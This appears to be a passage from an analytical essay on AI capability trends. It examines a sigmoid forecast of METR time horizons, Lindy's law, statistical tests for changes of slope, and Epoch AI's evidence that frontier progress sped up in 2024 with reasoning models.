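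f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)· … ·σ(x − kα)

For α of at least 2, they show that f stays within a factor of five of a pure exponential with growth rate k until x = 0. After the last inflection, f lies between 1/4 and 1, so it has nearly stopped growing. Between these two points, they describe progress as exponential with a shrinking base.

The growth rate of f is the sum of the terms 1 − σ(x − iα), which is roughly the number of components that haven't yet flattened. With four components, it falls from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and then 0, and the doubling time lengthens to 1.3, 2 and then 4 times its starting value. A logarithmic chart of such a product would bend downward at every inflection, long before the plateau. METR's chart shows no series of downward bends, and if anything has steepened since 2024.

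The broader idea still works if each component starts from 1 instead of 0, as reasoning does in the fitted model. If each new method eventually doubles the horizon and a new one arrives every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months, with small ripples, for as long as new methods keep coming. Until the supply of methods runs out, the chart shows no sign that it will. A long exponential trend is therefore consistent with the explanation that Ge and colleagues propose, but it doesn't show when the growth would end.

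They acknowledge most of these limits. All their errors measure fit to the data used to estimate the curves, their models have more parameters than METR's, and they call the comparison unfair because the loss functions differ. They also say that the multiplicative assumption needs much more testing and that two components leave out many causes of progress. They consider both the plateau and continued exponential growth plausible, but in the abstract they make the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even in the shorter term.

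### What later models did

METR estimated time horizons of about 110 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A logistic curve that reached its halfway point in June 2025, at a value between those two estimates, would level off at roughly four hours.

METR had already published a higher figure when the paper appeared. In December 2025 it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, so this estimate alone could not refute the sigmoid. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to the chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. It first estimated that model's horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected this to about 12 in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as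 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound is above the sigmoid's implied ceiling, so the result for Opus 4.6 could refute the sigmoid.

METR had meanwhile switched to a larger set of tasks, so the new estimates are not strictly comparable with those Ge and colleagues used. The switch is unlikely to explain a threefold gap. When METR (2026) combined the new estimates with the old ones for early models, the doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before.

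The two-component forecast took longer to test because it allowed growth until the middle of 2026. A seven-month doubling from GPT-5's horizon gives about seven hours by that July. The reasoning component would then be at its midpoint and the base component nearly flat, so the model allowed roughly one more doubling. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. The plateau had not arrived when either analysis implied it would.

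Forecasters who expected growth to continue also missed. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. After Opus 4.6, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. The first forecast now looks too low, and the second may prove too high. Small errors in the estimated growth rate can also produce large errors when an exponential is extrapolated.

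### How METR ran out of hard tasks

METR can locate a model's horizon only if its suite has plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. METR (2026) noted in February that most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. The suite had 19 longer software tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The task length at which the model's success rate crosses 50% therefore depends on a handful of long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

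A task suite that is too easy can create a false plateau. If METR had recorded every later model at 16 hours because its suite could measure no further, the chart would have flattened like a sigmoid regardless of the models' actual abilities. METR avoids this by reporting "at least 16 hours", but an analyst who treats those values as exactly 16 hours when fitting a curve recreates the false plateau.

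Long tasks cause a second problem, because most of them have no timed human attempts and METR relies on estimates of their length. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, as its economist Tom Cunningham has pointed out. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Even if METR had overstated only Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of 2.3, the model would still be above five hours. One untested possibility is that better engineers attempted the harder tasks, in which case their times would make those tasks look too short and the doubling time could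 be wrong.

METR replaced the saturated measurements in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on public models' ability to do AI research, and its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued on tasks that a program can check, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

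Poor results on a new kind of task show a low level of performance, not a slowdown, because there is no earlier series to compare them with. The same distinction applies to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares extrapolated horizons at an 80% success rate with internal data on real work at two AI companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If such a ratio stayed constant, the doubling time would be unchanged. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This is evidence about the trend, but four months is a very short period from which to infer a ceiling.

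### Alexander's reply and Lindy's law

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026). He agrees that every exponential eventually flattens but objects to the habit of assuming that it will do so now. His examples of this mistake include United Nations demographers, who repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters, who repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to do the same. He ranks the Wharton sigmoid first, because the next model released after the analysis landed far above the curve.

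Alexander recommends that forecasters first try to understand the process behind a trend, as an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet. If nobody understands the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Under this rule, if AI's current era began in 2019, the trend should continue for about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it ends within two.

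The 22% follows from one assumption, that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend is a years old and will last T years in all, the fraction a/T is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that it survives at least s more years is

a/(a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, the trend has a 7/9 chance of surviving two more years and a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending before then. Its median remaining life is seven years. The mean is infinite under this distribution, so the popular version of the law, that a trend will last "on average" as long again as it already has, is wrong if taken literally.

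The result depends heavily on the date chosen as the start of the trend. In explaining the rule, Alexander measures a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. If progress sped up with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the current trend was only 20 months old in May 2026, and the chance that it would end within two years rises to about 55%. The rule also doesn't predict whether progress will speed up or slow down when a trend ends. Progress may have sped up in 2024, so even a high chance of change is not a forecast of a plateau.

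We may also not be observing at a random moment. People study a trend when it has become dramatic, and in raw units a logistic curve is steepest around its inflection point. The law would then overestimate how long growth lasts. This bias may be weaker for AI, because forecasters were watching well before the horizons reached an hour.

The list of failed forecasts has a similar weakness, because Alexander chose cases in which somebody predicted a bend too early. It leaves out forecasters who predicted a bend correctly and those who expected a trend to continue when it was about to bend. The essay's own chart of airspeed records shows a trend that did stop, at about 3,500 km/h. A fair test would take many technologies at the same age, chosen without regard to what happened next, and count how many slowed down within a few years.

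The Wharton forecast failed whether or not Lindy's law holds. Alexander demands that sceptics either explain their model or accept the law, which is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who did propose a mechanism. However, they estimated the ceilings of both its components from the horizons themselves, which brings back the problem of early data. Measurements of the inputs could provide independent limits. For instance, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker base their forecast of slower horizon growth from about 2028 on OpenAI's projected compute spending, so analysts can compare actual spending with the projection without waiting for horizon growth to slow.

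## Statistical tests for a change of slope

The Wharton sigmoid fitted past time horizons closely and then failed on the next models. Claims that a trend has changed slope carry a similar risk, because two lines nearly always fit a series better than one. Statistical tests can check whether the improvement in fit is larger than chance would produce. The standard tests assume a straight trend, independent errors, plenty of data and a break date chosen without looking at the chart, and AI series can violate all four assumptions at once.

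### Two lines and the Bayesian information criterion

The simplest test fits one straight line to the whole series, then two lines that meet at a breakpoint, and compares the errors. Two lines can't fit worse than one, since the analyst could give both the same slope, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) supplies one:

BIC = n·ln(SSE/n) + k·ln n

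Here n is the number of points, SSE is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of fitted parameters. The preferred fit is the one with the lowest BIC. In its study of acceleration, Epoch AI uses this criterion to choose between a single line and a line with a breakpoint.

The first five scores in the nine-year example are 1.8%, 4.7%, 11.9%, 26.9% and 50%. Lines fitted to the first three and last three of these scores have slopes of 5 and 19 percentage points a year, a ratio of 3.8. The table compares four fits to the five scores.

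| Fit | Parameters | Sum of squared errors | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 167.1 | 20.8 |
| Two joined lines, break fixed at year 2 | 3 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Two joined lines, best break date (year 2.4) | 4 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| Quadratic curve | 3 | 1.7 | −0.7 |

The best pair of lines has a BIC 17 units lower than the single line, and statisticians usually treat a gap of more than 10 as very strong evidence for the model with the lower BIC. A conventional F-test with the break fixed at year 2 gives a p-value of 0.04. However, the same five points lie on one straight line when plotted in log-odds.

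The arithmetic is right, but the test treats every departure from the line as random noise. These data contain no noise and depart from the line because a bounded score follows a curve. More accurate measurements would only make the test reject the single line more firmly.

### The cost of searching for a break

If an analyst fixes the break date before seeing the data, the Chow test can compare the two segments. Most analysts instead put the break where the trend seems to bend. In effect, they run the test at every date and report the largest result. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual increase in false alarms is smaller, but still serious.

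When the date of a possible break is unknown, researchers can test every candidate date and use the largest test statistic, as the econometrician Richard Quandt proposed in 1960. The usual theory doesn't apply to this maximum, because the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, derived the maximum's distribution for a wide class of models. The corrected significance thresholds are much higher. In an example from Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012), a statistic for one parameter has to exceed 12.16 to be significant at the 1% level, compared with 6.63 if the date is fixed in advance.

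Even the corrected test gives too many false alarms in small samples, and a frontier series may have only 20 points. Hansen tests an equation for US economic growth that has seven parameters and about 200 quarterly observations. The largest statistic is 27, which would give a p-value of about 0.0003 if the break date had been fixed in advance. Andrews's correction raises the p-value to 0.008. Hansen then uses a bootstrap, simulating many datasets without a break, finding the largest statistic in each, and counting how often it is at least 27. This gives a p-value of 0.106, so the break is no longer significant.

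The search also has to leave out the ends of the series, because a line through two or three points is too unstable. Hansen recommends excluding the first and last 15%. With 20 record-holders, the latest break the test considers comes three models before the end, so the test is weakest in the period forecasters care about most. Andrews later devised a test for the end of a sample, which compares the errors on the newest points with the errors on every earlier block of the same length. The p-value is the share of earlier blocks that fit at least as badly. If an analyst tests three new models against 20 earlier ones, there are only 18 such blocks, so a single block that fits as badly as the new models puts the p-value above 5%.

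A trend can also break more than once. A single-break test easily misses a temporary surge, for example, because the pace is the same at the start and the end. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the standard solution in 1998, and *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews it along with later work. The method compares every way of dividing the series into a given number of segments and picks the one with the smallest squared error. This takes little computation for a short series, because 20 points contain at most 210 segments, and a program can fit each segment once and then combine the results.

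To decide how many breaks there are, Casini and Perron recommend first testing the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of any number up to a limit, usually five. If the test rejects no breaks, the analyst adds breaks one at a time until another would not significantly improve the fit. In simulations, this procedure estimated the number of breaks better than information criteria such as the BIC. In many models, an analyst can also find several breaks reliably by locating the largest, splitting the data there and searching each part. Casini and Perron cite a 2017 result showing that this method fails for breaks in a linear trend, so the analyst has to estimate all the dates together.

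The estimated date of a break can be very uncertain. Hansen's best estimate for the growth equation is the end of 1980. One standard method gives a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another, designed for small breaks, gives 1981 to 2011. The second interval is too wide to link the break to any particular event. In AI, a fitted break close to the release of the first reasoning models is weak evidence that they caused it unless the interval excludes other plausible dates.

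Using the date of an outside event avoids searching the data for a break date, but only if the analyst chose the event for reasons unrelated to the chart. There are enough model releases, new chips and training methods that an analyst can find an event near almost any bend, so picking one after seeing the chart is still a search.

### Errors that persist

The tests described so far work best when deviations from a trend fade quickly. In AI, the effect of a lucky advance may last, because developers build the next model on the previous one. In the extreme case, the series is a random walk with drift, which rises by a steady amount on average but has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line after a shock. Such a series can contain several stretches that look like separate trends even though its underlying average pace never changes.

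*The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) lists tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends as one of three major innovations in the field. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the errors varies. Both problems could affect capability indices, whose margins of error differ greatly between models.

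Casini and Perron describe tests for a slope change that work whether errors die out or persist. One test combines a comparison of slopes, for errors that die out, with a comparison of average gains per period, for errors that persist. An analyst can make a similar check informally by comparing the gains before and after the break. If they overlap heavily, the apparent change may be due only to chance, even if two lines fit well.

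### Smooth curves and jumps

A significant test result rejects a constant slope but does not establish that the slope changed suddenly, because any curved trend will also give a significant result if the data are good enough. In the five-point example, the quadratic has a lower BIC than either pair of lines, so the analyst can at least see that a gradual bend describes the data better.

One way to tell a smooth bend from a sharp corner is to look at the errors within each segment. In the example, the middle score of the first three lies 1.4 points below the line through them, and the middle score of the last three lies 2.7 points below theirs. Both segments are curved, as expected if a smooth curve had been cut in two. If two straight trends met at a corner, the errors would not show this pattern.

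The other check is to shorten the windows around the break. With two years on each side of year 2, the slope ratio is 3.8. With one year it is 2.1, and with half a year, using the underlying curve, it is 1.5. The ratio approaches 1 because a smooth curve has only one slope at any point, whereas at a real corner the ratio would stay the same as the windows got shorter.

Fitting joined lines can also make a jump look like a change of slope. Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year, plus a single extra 10 points between years 2 and 3, giving yearly values of 0, 10, 20, 40 and 50. Two lines that meet at year 2 have slopes of 10.9 and 15.1, an apparent speed-up of 39%. Separate lines fitted to years 0 to 2 and years 3 to 4 both recover the true slope of 10. An analyst should therefore fit a model that allows a jump before concluding that the pace changed. Epoch AI does this by fitting two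 independent lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models.

Epoch AI also fits several smooth curves, including a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. This is better practice than only comparing two lines with one, and it affects the conclusion, because several of the smooth curves fit the data nearly as well as two lines with a break between them.

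### Flexible curves that can absorb any break

Another approach is to use a single equation that can bend wherever the data require. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed the best-known example for AI. A scaling law describes how a model's error y falls as some quantity x, such as compute or training data, grows. The traditional form is a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With one break, the new form is

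y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here a is the error that remains at unlimited scale, and b moves the curve up or down. If a is zero, the slope on the logarithmic chart is −c₀ well before the break at d and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The break becomes more gradual as f increases, so the same equation covers both an abrupt change of slope and gradual curvature.

Each additional break adds a multiplying factor with three parameters to the equation. With enough breaks, the equation can fit any smooth curve, as Caballero and colleagues point out. An equation with five breaks has 18 parameters, about as many as there are models in a typical frontier series. A close fit therefore does not show that the breaks in the equation correspond to anything that happened. Caballero and colleagues also call any curve with at least one break "emergent", however smooth the break is, and nearly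 every curve they plot has one.

The stronger evidence for the equation comes from held-out data. The researchers fitted it to results at smaller scales, and it predicted results at larger scales better than four older forms did on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the largest-scale points available for fitting and keeping the number that predicts those points best.

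A test on four-digit addition shows the limits of this approach. A small model's performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only if their data extended to at least 720. Even with noiseless simulated data, they needed points up to about 415. A flexible curve can describe a break that has happened but can't predict one that lies well ahead, because the data before a sharp break contain almost no sign of it.

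*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolations from scaling curves are inherently uncertain and should not be given as a single best guess. In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extend the curves to let several inputs vary at once, including model size, training data and the number of inference steps. This could help to distinguish the effect of a new method from that of a surge in one input, although outsiders rarely have such data for frontier models. The robotics study *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits one-break versions of both equations to 47 checkpoints of models with up to 2 billion parameters, then measures their errors on 33 checkpoints of models with 4 and 8 billion.

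### Tests on unseen data

An analyst can apply the same principle to a trend over time by withholding the latest models and predicting their scores. In expanding-window validation, the analyst fits each candidate curve to the earliest few points, predicts the later ones, adds one more point to the fit and repeats. Epoch AI starts with enough data to give each curve at least four or five points. It measures errors on the next model and on all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and it chose the six-month error as its main measure in advance. Choosing among the five measures afterwards would have added another search.

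Testing on unseen data quickly reveals when a curve is too flexible, but a curve with a false break can still predict those data better than one without a break. The next table gives predictions from the first five scores in the nine-year example.

| Fit to years 0–4 | Year 5 (%) | Year 6 (%) | Year 7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 54.6 | 66.5 | 78.3 |
| Two lines, best break date | 73.1 | 96.2 | 119.3 |
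| Quadratic | 78.7 | 114.6 | 157.4 |
| One line in log-odds | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 |
| Actual score | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 |

The quadratic has the lowest BIC but makes the worst predictions for years 6 and 7. The two lines predict year 5 exactly, because the gain happens to be the same in the years before and after the score reaches 50%. An analyst who tried only the first three curves and checked their predictions one or two years ahead would conclude that the trend had broken at year 2.4. Validation can only rank the curves that are tried, so they must include a steady trend on a suitable scale.

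A strict test also has to avoid using information from the future. This is difficult with capability indices, because each new benchmark result can change the estimated capability of older models. As described, Epoch AI's procedure fits the curves only to earlier models, but takes their index values from a fit to the whole dataset. A stricter version would rebuild the index at each past date from the scores available then, before fitting the curves.

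The choice of starting date can also bias these tests. Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the next year. They acknowledge deliberately choosing the moment when reasoning models arrived, which makes the old trend look as bad as possible. Repeating the forecast from many starting dates would show how unusual that error was.

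### Dropping points and benchmarks

A real change of pace should not depend on a single AI model. Epoch AI removes each observation in turn and checks whether a different curve becomes the best predictor. A curve counts as "best-performing" if it outperforms the overall best curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test, and the 5% threshold is not a p-value.

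Dropping a model from a frontier series should also mean recomputing the frontier. Without that model, one released a month later might have set a record, and deleting only the original point would leave that record out.

Dropping some benchmarks tests whether a few of them produce the whole bend. In Ho and colleagues' trials with random sets of benchmarks, the average pace was fairly stable, but the ratio of the slope after a break to the slope before it can vary even when the average does not. For example, slopes of 4 before and 12 after have the same average as slopes of 7 and 9, but the ratio is 3 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. An analyst should therefore recalculate the ratio for each set of benchmarks. Dropping whole groups, such as all the coding or mathematics tests, also helps because closely related benchmarks can bend together for the same reason.

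### Frontier selection, release frequency and few observations

Using only record-setting models can make the slope appear to change when the underlying trend is steady. Suppose the trend rises 10 index points a year, and models released each quarter scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the best of five models will lie 5.8 points above the trend, and the best of 20 will lie 9.3 points above it. If developers went from five releases a quarter to 20 over a year, the frontier would gain an extra 3.5 points, equal to four months' progress. It would appear to advance 35% faster that year even though the typical model improved at the same rate as before.

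More frequent releases also give a period more weight in a fit. In ordinary regression every model counts equally, so a year with ten records has five times the influence of a year with two. Epoch AI therefore repeats its analysis with daily values, either carrying the current record forward or drawing a straight line between records. It also uses a series of only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is less sensitive to the number of minor variants.

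Daily values solve the weighting problem but make the data set look larger than it is. Sixteen records over two years become about 730 daily values, and the first term of the BIC grows in proportion to their number. The evidence for a break would then appear about 45 times as strong, even though no more models had been measured, so an analyst should not calculate an ordinary p-value from daily values. Epoch AI uses them to compare prediction errors and, when it tests stability, drops blocks of 10% of the series instead of single days.

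The real number of models limits what any test can find. Suppose the pace doubles from 8 points a year to 16, and each model's result has an independent error of 3 points. With six evenly spaced models in the year before the break and six in the year after, the standard error of the difference between the slopes is 5.1 points a year. The true difference of 8 is only 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant even if the date of the break is known. With two years and 12 models on each side, the standard error falls to 2.0 and the doubling becomes clear. A non-significant result soon after a suspected break is therefore no evidence that the pace stayed the same.

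Simulation can handle most of these problems together. The analyst simulates model scores from a steady trend, with realistic errors and release dates. The analyst then selects the record-holders, searches for the best break and records the slope ratio. After thousands of repetitions, the share of ratios at least as large as the real one is a p-value that accounts for the selection, the search and the small sample. This p-value depends on the assumed trend, so the analyst should also run the simulation with a smoothly curving trend.

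### Detecting an artificial acceleration

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how soon their index could reveal a sudden speed-up, such as one caused by AI systems automating AI research. In a typical run, they spread 600 simulated models over ten years, with capability rising steadily until the start of 2027 and faster after that. The difficulty of the 30 simulated benchmarks kept rising at the old pace. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers kept only scores between about 5% and 95%.

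They then hid the true capabilities, estimated them from the scores and fitted two lines to the frontier, estimating the break date as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold (2 when they applied the method to real data). They varied the acceleration (two-, four- or eightfold), the amount of noise and the share of models that sped up.

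With moderate noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise had by far the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

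In simulations with a constant pace of progress, the method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If an analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that progress has sped up, a detection would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation, and call its detection rule ad hoc. Epoch AI's summary for general readers gives the figure of two to three months but does not mention the false detections.

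High false-alarm rates are expected with this design. A few months after a break, the second slope is estimated from only a few record-holders, and leaving the break date free allows the fit to settle on the split with the most dramatic change. A fixed threshold for the ratio doesn't account for the ratio's uncertainty. A threshold based on simulations without a break could reduce false alarms to 5%, but detection would be slower.

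A break would probably be harder to detect in real data than in these simulations, where the scores follow the same logistic formula that the method fits and the trend is straight on both sides of a single break. Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. The published equation for the simulated capabilities also includes noise only before the break, which would make detection too easy if the researchers' code did the same.

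### A procedure for a new chart

A reader who sees a claimed break can work through these checks in order:

1. Write down the claim, including the series, both axes and the expected direction of the change. Note whether the break date came from an outside event chosen in advance or from the chart.
2. Correct the scores for guessing and faulty questions, remove those too close to the floor or ceiling, and convert the rest to log-odds or a capability index. If the break disappears, the scale probably caused it.
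3. Rebuild the frontier from all available models. Make a second series with a fixed selection rule, such as one developer's main releases, and see whether both series bend.
4. Fit one line, two joined lines, two separate lines and at least two smooth curves. Check for curvature within each segment, and shorten the windows around the break as far as the data allow.
5. Simulate a steady trend and a smooth curve with the same number of models, errors that persist to a realistic degree and the same search for a date. Count how often they produce a slope ratio as large as the observed one.
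6. Report a range for the slope ratio and another for the break date. If either is very wide, say that the data cannot settle the question.
7. Return to several past dates, rebuild the index with the scores then available and compare each curve's forecasts with later models. Choose the forecasting period before looking at the results.
8. Drop single models, groups of related benchmarks and whole developers, and recalculate the slope ratio each time.
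9. Publish what the old trend and the proposed new one predict for the next few releases, then compare both predictions with the results.

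## The 2024 speed-up in capability indices

The best-studied candidate for a regime change is a speed-up among frontier models in 2024. Epoch AI first reported it, using data on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record on the ECI. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to these records, trying 5,000 break dates and leaving out the first and last 10% of the period. The intervals in the table come from resampling the models and refitting the lines.

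| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The evidence for two lines over one was moderate. The BIC was 50.4 for one line and 47.0 for two, or odds of about six to one in favor of two, and two lines had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled datasets. Epoch AI had not yet compared the two-line fit with a smooth curve. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 scores has a BIC of 48.6, so these data barely distinguish a sharp break from gradual curvature.

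The old pace of 8 points a year is also an average of a fast period and a nearly flat one. The frontier rose by 22 points in the 15 months from DeepMind's Gopher to GPT-4, then by less than one point in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. The 22-point rise may be partly noise, since Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, and Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110.

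One of the 17 records also seems to have the wrong date. The dataset lists Gemini 1.5 Pro only once, in May 2024, but its score is roughly that of a September 2024 version in Epoch AI's later data. Correcting the date makes little difference, moving the break to early May and raising the slope ratio to about 2.0.

Epoch AI found a similar change in METR's time horizons, which began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. An independent analyst tested METR's trend by repeatedly removing a random fifth of the record-holders and refitting the rest, thousands of times in all. Two lines still described the data better than one, but the break usually came earlier than October 2024. Half of the dates fell between February and May 2024, and 90% fell between January 2023 and May 2024. These ranges understate the uncertainty, because subsets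 that share most of their points vary only about half as much as fresh samples would.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, after both the ECI interval and the resampled interval had ended. On these fits, the speed-up began too early for reasoning models to have caused it. But both fits force the two lines to meet, which can put the break in the wrong place if progress also jumped.

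### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader test that allowed for a jump. It used four measures of capability:

- The ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022.
- The logarithm of METR's time horizon, from the revised set of tasks.
- A mathematics index, which combines models' answers to individual questions from the hardest level of MATH, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and the competition site MathArena.
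- An index of results on WeirdML V2, the set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a single line, a line with an optional break, a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five smooth curves that accelerate at different rates. The slowest of these five adds a t·ln t term to a straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola.

Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window validation, mainly on their forecast errors in the six months after each cutoff date. The first forecasts used models released up to January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML.

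The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single line through the data since 2023. Two independent lines predicted best across the three measures. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This result held for record-setting models, developers' main numbered releases and daily values.

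The independent lines had an advantage over the other curves because they used each new model's type as well as its release date. Epoch AI chose the two types already knowing that reasoning models had done well. Several of the smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the study's evidence is stronger for faster progress than for a sharp break or a particular growth rate.

Epoch AI also cautions that "reasoning" refers to several changes that arrived within a few months of one another. Developers used more reinforcement learning, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more inference compute. The trend data alone cannot separate the effects of these changes.

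WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting its scores best and no sign of acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not emphasised in reinforcement learning. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so even a doubling of pace is easy to miss.

### The slow year after GPT-4

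Epoch AI updated the ECI result in September 2026. Its line for reasoning models runs through 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and rises by 14 points a year. The line for non-reasoning models runs through 10 records from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and rises by 6 points a year. After GPT-4.5, Epoch AI counts every model as a reasoning model.

On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The reasoning line is also steeper, so the two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. This helps explain the early dates from the joined fits, because a jump in September followed by faster progress can look like a change of slope more than half a year before the first reasoning model.

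But non-reasoning models seem to have sped up in 2024 as well. Their highest score rose from 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later. The earlier pace looks slow mainly because the trend line starts at GPT-4, which no model clearly beat for a year.

| Start of the non-reasoning line | Non-reasoning pace (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
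| GPT-4 with the score of its June 2023 update | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 10.8 | 1.3 |

The slow year was real, so leaving out GPT-4 probably understates the speed-up. But the slope ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3 without that one model, so it is not a reliable measure of how much reasoning models changed the pace. The second row shows how much GPT-4's score matters. The June 2023 update of GPT-4 scores four points lower than the original, and the original's interval is nine points wide.

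METR's data also show non-reasoning models keeping pace with reasoning models for a while. Epoch AI's copy of the data lists a horizon of 22 minutes for o1-preview and 30 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model. This may be because developers were already using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks such as coding before any of them released a model that reasons at length. If so, the new training method would have begun to raise the trend in the first half of 2024, and the models released that September would have added the jump.

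AI systems speeding up their own development is a much less likely cause of the 2024 speed-up, because coding agents could not yet do much of a researcher's work that year.

### Whether the measures share a bias

The ECI and the time horizon agree closely. According to Epoch AI's guide to the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, and 6 points a year means one every ten months. METR's own trend for models released in 2024 and 2025 is a doubling about every four months.

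The agreement would be more convincing if the two measures were independent, but they cover many of the same models and both rely on logistic curves. Both may also have a join between older, simpler tasks and newer ones that need many steps. Such a join could make steady progress look faster on both charts at about the same time, as Lewis argued in objecting to all vertical scales.

If the ECI sped up only because its benchmarks came to include more reasoning, an index with the same kind of task throughout should show no acceleration. WeirdML shows none, but the mathematics index does, even though its questions are all mathematical and the fit gives each one its own difficulty and slope. The mathematics index is an imperfect control, because its hardest questions are also among its newest. Still, a real acceleration that was strongest in mathematics and programming would explain all four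 results, while a faulty scale would explain the mathematics result only if the fit was also wrong about the harder questions.

The subject matter therefore limits the scope of the finding more than it casts doubt on it. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. That makes both fields natural targets for reinforcement learning, and developers worked hard to improve models in them. Progress on tasks without checkable answers may have sped up less, or not at all.

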